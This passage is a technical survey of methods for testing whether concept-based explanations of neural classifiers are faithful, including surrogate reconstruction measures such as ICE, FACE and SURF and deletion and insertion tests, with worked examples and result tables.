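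Another version, for single classes, uses only the inputs with a given true label. For squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, it gave high importance to a concept that resembled grass. Results like this can help to check whether a network relies on backgrounds.

ConceptSHAP does not measure how strongly a concept changes the output. When Yeh and colleagues appended phrases typical of each concept to the reviews, phrases from the first concept lowered the average positive score from 0.516 to 0.103, while those from the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second concept has the higher ConceptSHAP importance, which Yeh and colleagues suggest is because it helps to recognise mildly negative reviews that the first would miss.

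### A formula that needs no map

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, worked out how well the best map performs in the simplest case. They also replaced the true labels with the classifier's predictions, so the accuracy in the completeness formula becomes agreement with the classifier.

Let the classifier's prediction F(x) be +1 or −1, and let a single concept c(x) be +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. The best agreement that a map can reach is

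½ + ½ Σ |average of F(x) where c(x) = ℓ| × P(c(x) = ℓ)

with one term for ℓ = +1 and one for ℓ = −1. The reason is simple. The map sees only two possible inputs, so it can give one answer when the concept is present and one when it is absent. The best answer for each group is whatever the classifier predicts most often there. If the average prediction in a group is e, the more common prediction has a share of (1 + |e|)/2, and weighting these shares by the sizes of the groups gives the formula.

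For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs show stripes, and the classifier labels 160 of these and 40 of the other 800 "zebra". With "zebra" coded as +1 and "not zebra" as −1, its average output is 0.6 on the striped photographs and −0.9 on the others, so the best agreement is ½ + ½(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.92. Answering "zebra" exactly when there are stripes achieves this, matching the classifier on 160 + 760 = 920 photographs.

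In this example, completeness also depends on the baseline a_r. A concept that had nothing to do with zebras would still reach 0.80, because the map could always output "not a zebra". If a_r is 0.5, for random guessing between two classes, the irrelevant concept has a completeness of 0.6 and stripes have 0.84. If a_r is the share of the most common prediction, the irrelevant concept gets 0 and stripes get 0.6.

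Feng and colleagues describe completeness as a measure of sufficiency, or whether knowing the concept tells you the prediction. Their version needs no access to the network because they take the concept's value from labels attached to the image, but this means a concept can score perfectly even if the network doesn't use it. For example, correct captions would score perfectly for a network that uses only the pictures.

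### Inverting a factorisation

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, rebuild activations without training a map. Their method, ICE, relies on the fact that a matrix factorisation already contains instructions for undoing itself:

1. Run images of one class through the network up to the last convolutional layer. Each position in each image gives one row of the activation matrix A.
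2. Factorise A with NMF, so that A = UVᵀ + R, where R is the residual that the concepts fail to capture.
3. For a new image, keep V fixed and find the non-negative scores that fit its activations best.
4. Multiply the scores by Vᵀ to rebuild the activations, and pass the result through the remaining layers.

In many image networks, those remaining layers only average over positions and apply one linear step. Writing wⱼ for the weights of class j and bⱼ for its constant term, the class score is then

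fⱼ(x) = (average row of U) · Vᵀwⱼ + (average row of R) · wⱼ + bⱼ

The importance of the concepts for class j is therefore Vᵀwⱼ, which is exact and the same for every image. The middle term is the explanation's error. A small residual that points along wⱼ can cause a large error, even though a large residual at right angles to wⱼ causes none.

The same procedure works for a codebook, where the rebuilt row is the nearest entry. Zhang and colleagues included this case by running k-means instead of NMF.

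They measured fidelity in two ways. Fid_c is the top-class agreement between the classifier f and the rebuilt classifier f̂. Fid_r is a relative error in the scores, so lower is better:

Fid_r = Σ |f(x) − f̂(x)| / (Σ |f(x)| + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species, with a separate factorisation for each class. PCA did best on both measures, NMF came close, and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying with the rebuilt version reduced accuracy by 2–5% for PCA and NMF.

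These tests were easier to pass than they appear from the formulas. Fid_c included only the top five classes as candidates, so the rebuilt classifier could not choose any of the other 995 ImageNet classes by mistake. Fid_r compared only the true class's score, so errors in the other classes' scores did not affect the result.

PCA had the best fidelity, but its concepts were the hardest to understand. In an experiment, 157 participants saw a highlighted part of an image and chose the matching concept from five options. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, they chose correctly 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA, compared with 20% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues' main argument for NMF is that its concepts are much easier to understand than PCA's, with only slightly lower fidelity.

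### Fitting the predictions as well as the activations

A factorisation that approximates the activations closely can still change the predictions. Suppose a classifier multiplies the two numbers in an activation by 50 to get its scores for zebra and cab. For the activation (1.00, 1.02), it gives cab a probability of 0.73. If the factorisation rebuilds this activation as (1.02, 1.00), the error is only 2% of the activation's length, but the probability of cab falls to 0.27 and the classifier chooses zebra.

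Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, address this by including the predictions in the factorisation. They look for non-negative matrices U and V that minimise

½ ‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the classifier's list of class probabilities from the original activations, and q is the list from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ), is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets the weight of the KL divergence relative to the activation error. The usual update rules for NMF do not work with the extra term, so FACE uses gradient descent and sets any negative entries to zero after each step.

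Pinsker's inequality bounds Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ| by √(2 KL), so a small divergence guarantees that the probabilities pⱼ and qⱼ are close. The activation error alone gives no such guarantee.

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and with CRAFT, which applies NMF to crops of images. They used ten ImageNet classes, five classes of everyday objects and animals from the COCO dataset, and four attributes from CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. Each explanation had 25 concepts per class. The table gives the mean squared error of the activations and the KL divergence of the predictions, and lower is better for both.

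| Network and data | ICE: activations | ICE: KL | CRAFT: activations | CRAFT: KL | FACE: activations | FACE: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.497 | 0.220 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.462 | 0.458 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.375 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.117 | 0.469 | 0.191 | 0.400 | 0.180 | 0.221 |
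| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.111 | 0.631 | 0.192 | 0.793 | 0.166 | 0.296 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.135 | 0.121 | 0.247 | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.022 |

ICE has the smallest activation error in every row but never the smallest divergence, which supports the claim that activation error is a poor guide to faithfulness. With FACE, the rebuilt ResNet-34 kept the correct class on every image, whereas with CRAFT it did so on only 40% of images of trains. The network had originally classified all the images correctly, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether FACE reproduces a network's mistakes.

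It is less clear that the KL term caused the improvement. When Bhusal and colleagues varied the term's weight, λ, on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 for every value they tried from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. The smallest value effectively removes the term, and 10⁻⁵ is the value they recommend for ImageNet and COCO. Larger values increased the divergence, up to 1.87, apparently because of difficulties with the optimisation. The choice of starting matrices had a large effect. For the class "golf", replacing random matrices with ones from a standard decomposition cut the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09.

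Some of FACE's advantage may therefore come from how it starts and runs the optimisation, but two results suggest that the KL term matters. Replacing it with a squared error on the class scores raised the divergence on ImageNet from 0.220 to 0.315. On CelebA, where λ was 10⁵, the divergence fell by the largest proportion. Running the same optimiser from the same starting point with λ = 0 on all three datasets would show how much the term contributes.

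The remaining errors are also larger than they seem. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the average of Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ| on ImageNet was 0.532. This means that, on average, about 27% of the probability (half of 0.532) would have to move between classes to make the rebuilt prediction match the classifier's. Pinsker's inequality guaranteed only that this share would be below 39%.

### A surrogate with nothing to train

Kumar and Ahuja think that these ways of rebuilding the output give too favourable a picture. In their paper, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, they set three requirements for a surrogate and its error measure:

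- **The surrogate should be as simple as possible.** It stands for the reasoning that a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If it is a neural network, the difficulty has only moved.
- **It should use every part of the explanation.** If an explanation lists concept importances, wrong importances should make the score worse.
- **The error should cover all classes**, not only the predicted or the true one.

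They judge that the completeness score and ICE's measures fail all three. Both reconstruct the activation before computing the output, leave out the importances, and check only one class per input.

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), has no parameters to train. The surrogate's score for class j is

sⱼ(x) = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ uⱼᵢ(x)

where uⱼᵢ(x) is the score of the i-th concept for class j and αⱼᵢ is its importance. If the activation still has several positions, the surrogate adds up the result over all of them. This form comes from the classifier's own last layer, which computes a · wⱼ plus a constant. Dividing wⱼ by its length gives a direction, and the length itself can serve as the importance. One concept per class is then enough to reproduce the last layer exactly.

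SURF uses two error measures. For n inputs and C classes, they are

score error = (1/nC) Σ Σ |fⱼ(x) − sⱼ(x)|

probability error = (1/2n) Σ Σ |pⱼ(x) − p̂ⱼ(x)|

where p and p̂ are the class probabilities of the classifier and the surrogate. The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and has a plain meaning: it is the share of probability that has to move to make the two lists equal. Kumar and Ahuja prefer it to the KL divergence, which is useful for comparing explanations but has no obvious scale for judging one alone. For the photograph to which the classifier gave probabilities of 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01, a surrogate with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an error of 0.47.

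They report errors for both raw scores and probabilities because either can be misleading alone. Raw scores have no fixed scale, and averaging their errors over a hundred classes gives the predicted class little weight. A surrogate can get the probabilities nearly right by reproducing the top class and ignoring the rest.

### Perfect and random explanations

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 categories. The perfect explanation used the last layer's own directions and lengths. The partly random one kept the directions but drew the importances at random between 0 and 1. The fully random one also used random directions. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation zero error, the partly random one more, and the fully random one the most.

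| Explanation | Surrogate | Top-class agreement | Score error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | learned map | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Perfect | ICE | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | SURF | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Random importances | learned map | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | ICE | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Random importances | SURF | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| Fully random | learned map | 97.6% | 168.2 | 0.125 |
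| Fully random | ICE | 3.3% | 3.17 | 0.882 |
| Fully random | SURF | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |

Only SURF ranks the explanations in the right order. ICE's measure scores random and perfect importances the same because it never uses them. The learned map, which is Kumar and Ahuja's version of Yeh and colleagues' surrogate, reverses the order. It agrees with the classifier on 9% of images when the explanation is perfect and on 97.6% when it is random.

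The second of those figures shows the risk of using a trained surrogate. The map has about a million parameters and trains on the classifier's outputs, so it can learn to pick the right class from meaningless directions. Its score error of 168 shows that it reproduces almost nothing else. When Kumar and Ahuja trained it to minimise the error in the scores instead, agreement was about 6% for all three explanations.

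The 9% is probably a failure of training, because a map that passes this part of the test exists. It multiplies each concept score by a fixed vector whose inner product with every wⱼ equals the length of wⱼ. This puts 101 conditions on the vector's 2,048 entries, and a solution exists whenever the classes' weight vectors are linearly independent, as they very likely are here.

The test also differs from Yeh and colleagues' proposal in that their map receives the scores of all the concepts together, whereas the map here receives one class's score at a time. The 9% is therefore weak evidence about the original completeness score. The concern about random directions probably applies to that score too, since 101 random directions together preserve much of the information in an activation. A high score for random directions would be consistent with Yeh and colleagues' definition, because completeness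 measures only whether the concept scores contain enough information, but it would be a poor reason to believe an explanation.

SURF was guaranteed to succeed on the perfect explanation because Kumar and Ahuja built that explanation by rewriting the last layer in the form of their surrogate, so combining the two gives back the last layer. The random explanations are more informative. With random importances, the surrogate still agreed with the classifier on the top class 97.5% of the time, though its probabilities were almost as wrong as with random directions. This is strong evidence against relying on top-class agreement alone.

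### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods of finding concepts, with five concepts per class. CDISCO finds directions with a singular value decomposition, a technique closely related to PCA. MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that works on image segments. The sparse autoencoder had 505 concepts shared among the 101 classes, with five active at a time. "Rank correlation" measures how closely the surrogate's ranking of the classes matches the classifier's, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for the same ResNet-50.

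| Method | Score error | Probability error | Top-class agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

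Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Five of the seven look good when judged by agreement, and ICE is nearly perfect, but ICE misplaces 63% of the total probability and even the sparse autoencoder misplaces about a fifth. CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP all have slightly worse score errors than the random directions from the earlier test, which had an error of 3.17 on this network.

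The ranking is less stable on other networks. The sparse autoencoder had the smallest errors on both VGG11 and InceptionV3, but it matched VGG11's chosen class on only 62% of images, compared with 94% for ICE. On InceptionV3 it matched on 72%, compared with 89% for MCD. The best method therefore depends on whether an analyst mainly wants to reproduce the chosen class or cares about all the probabilities.

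On a task of estimating people's ages, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6. The network's average error was 5.1 years.

### How far to trust the comparison

Part of the error in these results may come from the units of the importances. SURF uses the importances as weights in a sum of concept scores, but several methods don't define them as weights. ConceptSHAP values are shares of a completeness score and CRAFT's importances are shares of the variance in the output, so neither has the scale of a class score. But for MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the last layer's weights, which suits their surrogate exactly.

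CRAFT's scores seem to be on the wrong scale. Its surrogate picks the same class as the classifier 90.6% of the time, but its probability error of 0.878 is almost the same as for random directions, whose scores carry so little information that the probabilities come out nearly equal. Multiplying all of CRAFT's scores by one large number could remove much of this error without changing the agreement. It could not correct the order of the other classes, which has a rank correlation of only 0.07. Fitting one such constant for each method on the training images would distinguish explanations with the wrong scale from those with the wrong content.

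A related problem may affect a second task, in which a network predicts whether each of several attributes is present in a photograph of a face. CRAFT's accuracy on this task was 19.6%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its concept scores and importances are never negative, so their sum can't be either, and the surrogate may have predicted "present" almost every time.

Kumar and Ahuja could fairly reply that users will naturally read these importances as weights. If the numbers don't add up to the prediction, the explanation is misleading whatever its designers intended. That is a good argument for publishing importances in usable units, but it doesn't show that the underlying concepts are wrong.

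Methods that find separate concepts for each class face another difficulty. ICE learns its "zebra" concepts from pictures the network classifies as zebras, and SURF then uses them to compute the zebra score of every picture, including those of cabs. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one of the main reasons for the large errors. Testing the concepts on cabs is fair if they are meant to explain why the network classified a picture as a zebra rather than a cab, since that requires getting the zebra score right for cabs too, but not if they are only meant to describe how zebras differ from one another.

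Each method also had five concepts per class, but the vocabularies weren't equally large, because an MCD concept contains several directions and five of them hold more information than five of ICE's. SURF's surrogate uses simple arithmetic, but a person would have to weigh 505 concept scores to work out all the class scores by hand. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the surrogate represents what a reader does mentally.

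The most important restriction is that SURF applies only to the final linear layer. After any earlier layer, class scores are no longer a weighted sum of the concepts, so a linear surrogate would produce errors even for a perfect explanation. Codebooks and sparse autoencoders are often most interesting in those earlier layers, where substantial computation remains. To test them there, an analyst has to rebuild the activation and run the rest of the network on it, as ICE and FACE do. The analyst can still use SURF's two error measures and include random symbols as a baseline.

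## Deleting and restoring symbols

Rebuilding the output from all the symbols shows whether they are sufficient together, but not whether an explanation ranks them correctly. A deletion test checks the ranking by removing symbols one at a time and recording how the classifier responds:

1. Rank the k symbols by their stated importance for a class.
2. Record the classifier's score for that class with every symbol present.
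3. Remove the top symbol and record the score again, then remove the second as well, and continue until none is left.
4. Repeat the test with the symbols in random order and in reverse order.

A deletion test removes the most important symbols first, so the score should fall quickly at first if the stated importances are right. An insertion test starts with no symbols and restores the most important ones first, so under the same condition the score should rise quickly.

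### Reading the curves

The usual summary of a deletion curve is the area under it. If S(m) is the score after m removals, then

area = (1/k) Σ [S(m − 1) + S(m)] / 2

where m runs from 1 to k. This is the average height of the curve. Suppose four symbols contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a class score of 10.

| Order of removal | Scores | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 3.75 |
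| Random (average) | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 5.00 |
| Least important first | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 6.25 |

Inserting the symbols in order of importance gives scores of 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, and the area under this curve is also 6.25. Restoring only the top symbol leaves the same symbols in place as deleting the other three from the bottom up. If both tests fill the gaps the same way, the insertion curve is the reverse-order deletion curve read from right to left, so reporting both adds no information.

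Some symbols lower a class's score. If the second symbol contributed −3 instead of 3, removing the symbols from largest to smallest, ignoring sign, would change the score from 4 to 0, 3, 1 and then 0. The score rises after the second removal even though the sizes are correct, so an analyst needs to know whether the importance values are signed.

The random order is needed as a control because removing more symbols usually does more damage in any order. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) describes a deletion test on CLIP, a network that labels an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Removing the top concept changed 5.9% of predictions, and removing the top ten changed 16.9%, but that increase is weak evidence for the ranking. The class scores are better evidence, since they fell by 0.031 for the first concept and by about 0.020 for each of the sixth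 to tenth. The order therefore looks sensible, although the top concept matters only about one and a half times as much as those lower down.

Areas from different classifiers are also hard to compare. *CBM-Bench* (2026) tests several concept bottleneck models by setting their concepts to zero and measuring task performance. On PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled object parts, the standard model has a deletion area of 0.062 and an insertion area of 0.652. A variant called ARCBM has areas of 0.010 and 0.095, so it does better on deletion but much worse on insertion. Either ARCBM performs poorly even with all its concepts, or it needs nearly all of them at once. Publishing the score at the start of each curve would show which is true.

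### Removing pixels, weights or concept scores

Papers differ in what they delete and what they replace it with. Kumar and Ahuja catalogued the tests used with five methods of finding concepts.

| Test | What it alters | Replacement | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | pixels | grey | accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | pixels | grey | number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
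| CDISCO, second test | weights | zero | accuracy |
| CRAFT | concept scores | zero | class score |
| MCD | pixels | inpainting | accuracy |
| HU-MCD | pixels | a mask that the network ignores | accuracy |

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) tested ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, using Inception-V3 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes. They cut each photograph into segments, matched each segment to the most similar concept, and then removed or restored one concept after another. Removing the top five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. Restoring only the top five recovered about 80% of the original accuracy.

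Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted random and reverse orders, but these controls don't account for segment size. If important concepts tend to cover more of the picture, deleting them first also removes more pixels. Deleting random segments with the same total area would be a fairer control.

Deleting a concept from the weights does not change the image. *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced CDISCO, whose second test sets the weights associated with a concept to zero. For a linear layer, removing a direction from the weights has the same effect on the scores as removing it from every activation. But the change applies to all inputs and may disrupt other concepts that depend on the same weights.

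CRAFT's test works on the concept scores. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, factorise the activations of a ResNet-50 with NMF, set one concept's scores to zero, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network. They used this test on more than 100,000 images to compare two ways of ranking the same concepts. Their own ranking uses the total Sobol index, which they calculate by multiplying each concept score by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1:

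Tᵢ = (average variance of the class score when only Mᵢ varies) / (variance when all of them vary)

In the example with contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the indices are 16/30, 9/30, 4/30 and 1/30. A contribution of −3 would have the same index as a contribution of 3, so the index does not show whether a concept counts for or against the class.

The alternative was the TCAV score, the share of a class's images for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the class score. The Sobol ranking gave steeper deletion and insertion curves, and did so for PCA and two other factorisations as well. But TCAV was a weak baseline because it ignores the size of the effect. Two concepts that always raise the class score both get a TCAV score of 1, even if one raises it ten times as much.

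The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the Sobol index measures the effect of reducing concept scores and the test then sets those scores to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises a similar issue for explanations that rank words. In theory, an importance score calculated by zeroing a feature should do best in a deletion test that tracks the predicted probability, because both measure nearly the same thing.

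Sobol rankings have since done less well on larger vocabularies. *FaCT* (2025) compares them with its own contribution scores on the same set of concepts. Deleting concepts in order of contribution score reduced both the class score and accuracy more sharply than deleting them in Sobol order. The paper suggests that measures designed for a few concepts per class may not scale well to large vocabularies that all classes share.

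### Deletion curves for film reviews

In a doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan (2024) applied the same approach to text. Jourdan used RoBERTa, a language model, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. NMF requires non-negative activations, so Jourdan added a step to the classification head that sets negative values to zero. The explanation therefore describes this modified network. After factorising its activations, Jourdan ranked the concepts by total Sobol index and deleted or inserted them in that order.

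The stated order did better than a random one in both tests, and much better than the reverse. Jourdan averaged the curves over ten sets of 10,000 reviews and reported standard deviations. IMDB has only 50,000 reviews, so the sets must overlap, and the standard deviations probably understate the uncertainty. The comparison with random order is still useful evidence that the ranking carries information about this classifier. It does not show that the concepts mean what their names suggest, because Jourdan chose names such as "boring/stupid movie" by reading the words associated with each concept.

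### Small additions and full ablation

Deletion is the largest change that one can make to a symbol, but a very small change can also reveal whether the output depends on it. Li and colleagues defined both kinds of test in the same terms. Let c(a) be a concept's value for an activation a, and let a′ be the altered activation. The faithfulness of the concept is

average over activations of D(g(a), g(a′))

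where g is the rest of the network and D measures the change in its output. For a concept with direction v and value c(a) = v · a, the two alterations are:

- **Small addition:** a′ = a + εv, where ε approaches zero. This measures how steeply the output changes in the concept's direction.
- **Full ablation:** a′ = a − (v · a / v · v) v. This is the activation closest to a for which the concept's value is zero.

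For a sparse autoencoder, c(a) is v · a + b when that is positive and zero otherwise. Ablation subtracts ((v · a + b) / (v · v)) v if the concept is active and changes nothing if it isn't.

Small additions and full ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a concept matters to a class score. Suppose the score equals the concept's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. When the concept's value is 3, a small addition has no effect, while full ablation lowers the score from 1 to 0.

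Li and colleagues studied language models, for which the "class" is the next word. They measured the change in output in four ways: the model's training loss, the KL divergence between its predictions before and after the alteration, the score of the word it had originally predicted, and the score of the correct word. They used each measure with both alterations, except that they left out KL divergence for small additions because it was too slow to compute. In the remaining seven combinations, they gave more weight to activations in which the concept was strongly active.

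To check the measures, they took 100 single neurons and 100 sparse-autoencoder concepts from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They scored each concept on ten batches of text with 327,680 tokens in total. They then applied two standards from psychological testing, both with a minimum of 0.9:

- **Test–retest reliability** is the correlation between the results of two identical runs.
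- **Subset consistency** is the extent to which different batches rank the concepts alike. They measured it with Cronbach's alpha, [J/(J − 1)] × [1 − Σ var(Xⱼ)/var(X)], where Xⱼ holds the concepts' scores on batch j, X is the sum over all J batches, and each variance is across concepts.

The seven faithfulness measures contain no randomness, so all of them were bound to pass the first check. One of them, small additions with training loss, failed the second. Three readability measures also failed at least one check, including one that used GPT-4 to describe each concept, at about a dollar per concept.

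Reliability shows only that a measure is consistent, so Li and colleagues also tested validity, which is whether it measures the right thing. For readability, they compared automatic measures with three people's ratings of 200 concepts. The correlations between pairs of raters were 0.72 to 0.81. The best automatic measure used the similarity between the words that activate a concept most, and had a rank correlation of 0.70 with people's ratings of those words. An equivalent measure for the words that a concept makes more likely reached 0.80.

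Faithfulness had no reference to compare against, so Li and colleagues checked that the faithfulness measures correlated with one another. The correlations averaged about 0.5, while those with readability were between 0 and 0.3. The results were similar for other layers and for GPT-2. This is reasonable evidence that faithfulness and readability are separate qualities, but weaker evidence that the measures capture faithfulness. Agreement was highest between measures that shared an alteration or a way of measuring the output, so some of it probably comes from their shared design. If ablation gave misleading results, all the measures based on it could be wrong together.

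Li and colleagues also found that sparse-autoencoder concepts scored better on these measures than neurons did, and that a direction learned from labelled examples of harmful questions scored better still. The last comparison is between one hand-picked concept and the average of 100 automatically discovered ones, so it is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

### When two symbols do the same job

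Suppose a classifier has one symbol for stripes and one for a mane, each with a value of 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Its zebra score is the larger of the two values, so either symbol is enough for a score of 1. The table compares this classifier with one that needs both symbols.

| Symbols left in place | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes and mane | 1 | 1 |
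| Stripes only | 1 | 0 |
| Mane only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Deleting either stripes or the mane alone doesn't change the first classifier's score, just as deleting a symbol it never used wouldn't. Deleting one symbol at a time, and restoring each before deleting the next, would therefore make both seem irrelevant. Deleting both together lowers the score to 0, which shows that the classifier does use them.

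A deletion test eventually removes both symbols, but the curve drops only when it removes the second. The curve is 1, 1, 0 in either order, with an area of 0.75, so it can't show which symbol should rank higher.

Testing every pair takes k(k − 1)/2 deletions, or 300 for 25 symbols and 127,260 for 505. This still isn't enough when three symbols can replace one another. The total Sobol index takes less computation because it varies all the symbols together. In the zebra example, stripes and mane each have a total index of 0.6. These add up to more than 1 because each includes the effect of their interaction.

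Comparing insertion with deletion can also reveal redundancy. In the first classifier, restoring one symbol recovers the full score, but deleting one does not lower it. Bhusal and colleagues describe this pattern in their tests of concept explanations, where a few concepts can be enough to recover accuracy even though removing them does not fully disrupt the predictions. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, ICE scored 0.91 for insertion but only 0.48 for deletion, where higher is better on both. CRAFT scored 0.93 for insertion and 0.75 for deletion.

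Redundancy is likely whenever a method splits one idea into several symbols. ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all of similarly high importance. Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network represented them differently or whether they should count as one concept. Deleting them one at a time and then together would help answer that.

### No neutral replacement

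Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests and compare class scores with SURF instead. They first object that nobody knows how to delete a concept without affecting anything else. Even a patch of mid-grey, which is the zero value for Inception-V3's inputs, may not be neutral, because it may look like asphalt, which is common in photographs of police vans.

Their second objection is that the altered input or activation may be unlike any that the classifier normally processes. A network can behave unpredictably in such cases, so the score may fall because the input is unusual rather than because the concept is important. Kumar and Ahuja cite a case in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features.

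A small example shows both problems. If an activation is (1, 1) and a concept has the direction (0.6, 0.8), full ablation subtracts 1.4 times this direction and leaves (0.16, −0.12). If another concept corresponds to the first number, its value unintentionally drops from 1 to 0.16. The second number becomes negative, which is impossible in a layer with non-negative activations. CRAFT avoids negative values because it rebuilds the activation as a sum of non-negative parts, but the remaining combination of parts may still never occur in practice.

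Zero is a particularly doubtful replacement for a symbol that is nearly always present. If a symbol adds 5 to a class score for every input, setting it to zero lowers the score by 5, while setting it to its average changes nothing. *FaCT* addresses this by repeating some of its deletion tests in early layers without removing the few "always-on" concepts, and its contribution scores still gave the sharpest drop.

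Other vocabularies have no natural zero. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) divides a signal into segments and gives each segment concept scores that add up to 1, so the scores can never all be zero. Equal scores for every concept, or the average scores from the training data, would at least add up to 1. A codebook has the same problem because every position must have an entry. Replacing a deleted entry with the next nearest one keeps the symbols valid, but the new entry may carry much the same information.

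The strength of the second objection depends on where the symbols are deleted. If only a linear layer follows the deletion, each symbol adds a fixed amount to the class score whichever other symbols are present, so an unusual combination can't cause erratic behaviour. Kumar and Ahuja's own comparison of methods uses such a layer. The objection is much stronger for earlier layers, where the remaining computation is nonlinear.

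It also applies more to falling scores than to rising ones. Ghorbani and colleagues placed segments from a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. The collages look nothing like photographs, but if that had made the network's outputs unreliable, it would have been unlikely to pick the right class out of 1,000 so often. The correct answers are therefore good evidence that the segments are sufficient for those classes, whereas wrong answers would have been harder to interpret.

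### Attempts to make deletion more realistic

**Inpainting** fills the gap with plausible image content, as in MCD's test. It requires a separate generative model, and the result depends on what that model fills in. If part of a zebra's flank is missing, for example, the model may well restore the stripes. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) cites evidence that filled-in images can also be unlike real data, and regenerates the input instead. As a control, it deletes an equal number of random concepts. This helps separate the effect of deleting the chosen concepts from the effect of editing the input, if both edits are equally disruptive.

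**Masked inference** makes the network ignore the deleted region, so nothing has to replace it. HU-MCD's version simulates running the network on an irregularly shaped image. This requires changes to the network's architecture, so Kumar and Ahuja could include HU-MCD in only one of their three tasks. Masking also leaves some information behind, because a zebra-shaped hole still suggests a zebra. The video paper credits an earlier test, ROAD, with showing that a mask's shape can reveal the class.

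**Averaging over real values** replaces a symbol's score with scores from other inputs and averages the resulting outputs. The result can differ from the output for the average score. For example, if a symbol's score is equally often 0 or 2 and the output is its square, the average output is 2, but the output for the average score is 1. With 25 symbols and 100 replacements for each, the method takes 2,500 extra runs per input. This is practical if only the last layers have to run again, but replacing pixels takes much more computation.

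The choice of replacements matters more than the amount of computation. Scores drawn from random inputs can create combinations that never occur, such as a zebra's mane with a cab's paintwork. Drawing scores only from similar inputs avoids this, but most animals with a zebra's mane also have stripes, so the draw usually restores the deleted symbol. Deleting stripes would then have little effect even if the classifier relied on them completely. Kumar and Ahuja accept that averaging is more accurate than a constant replacement, but point out that it requires a good model of the data. A practical check is to run the test twice, once with zeros and once with random real scores. If the stated order beats a random order both times, the conclusion doesn't depend on one replacement.

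**Retraining** makes the altered inputs familiar by training a new classifier on them. The video paper attributes this approach to ROAR, which aimed to separate the importance of the deleted content from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. A curve with ten deletion steps requires ten new classifiers, and the random and reverse orders require more. But the new classifiers may not use the same information as the original. If the original relied only on stripes, a classifier retrained without them could learn to use the mane, and its accuracy would barely fall.

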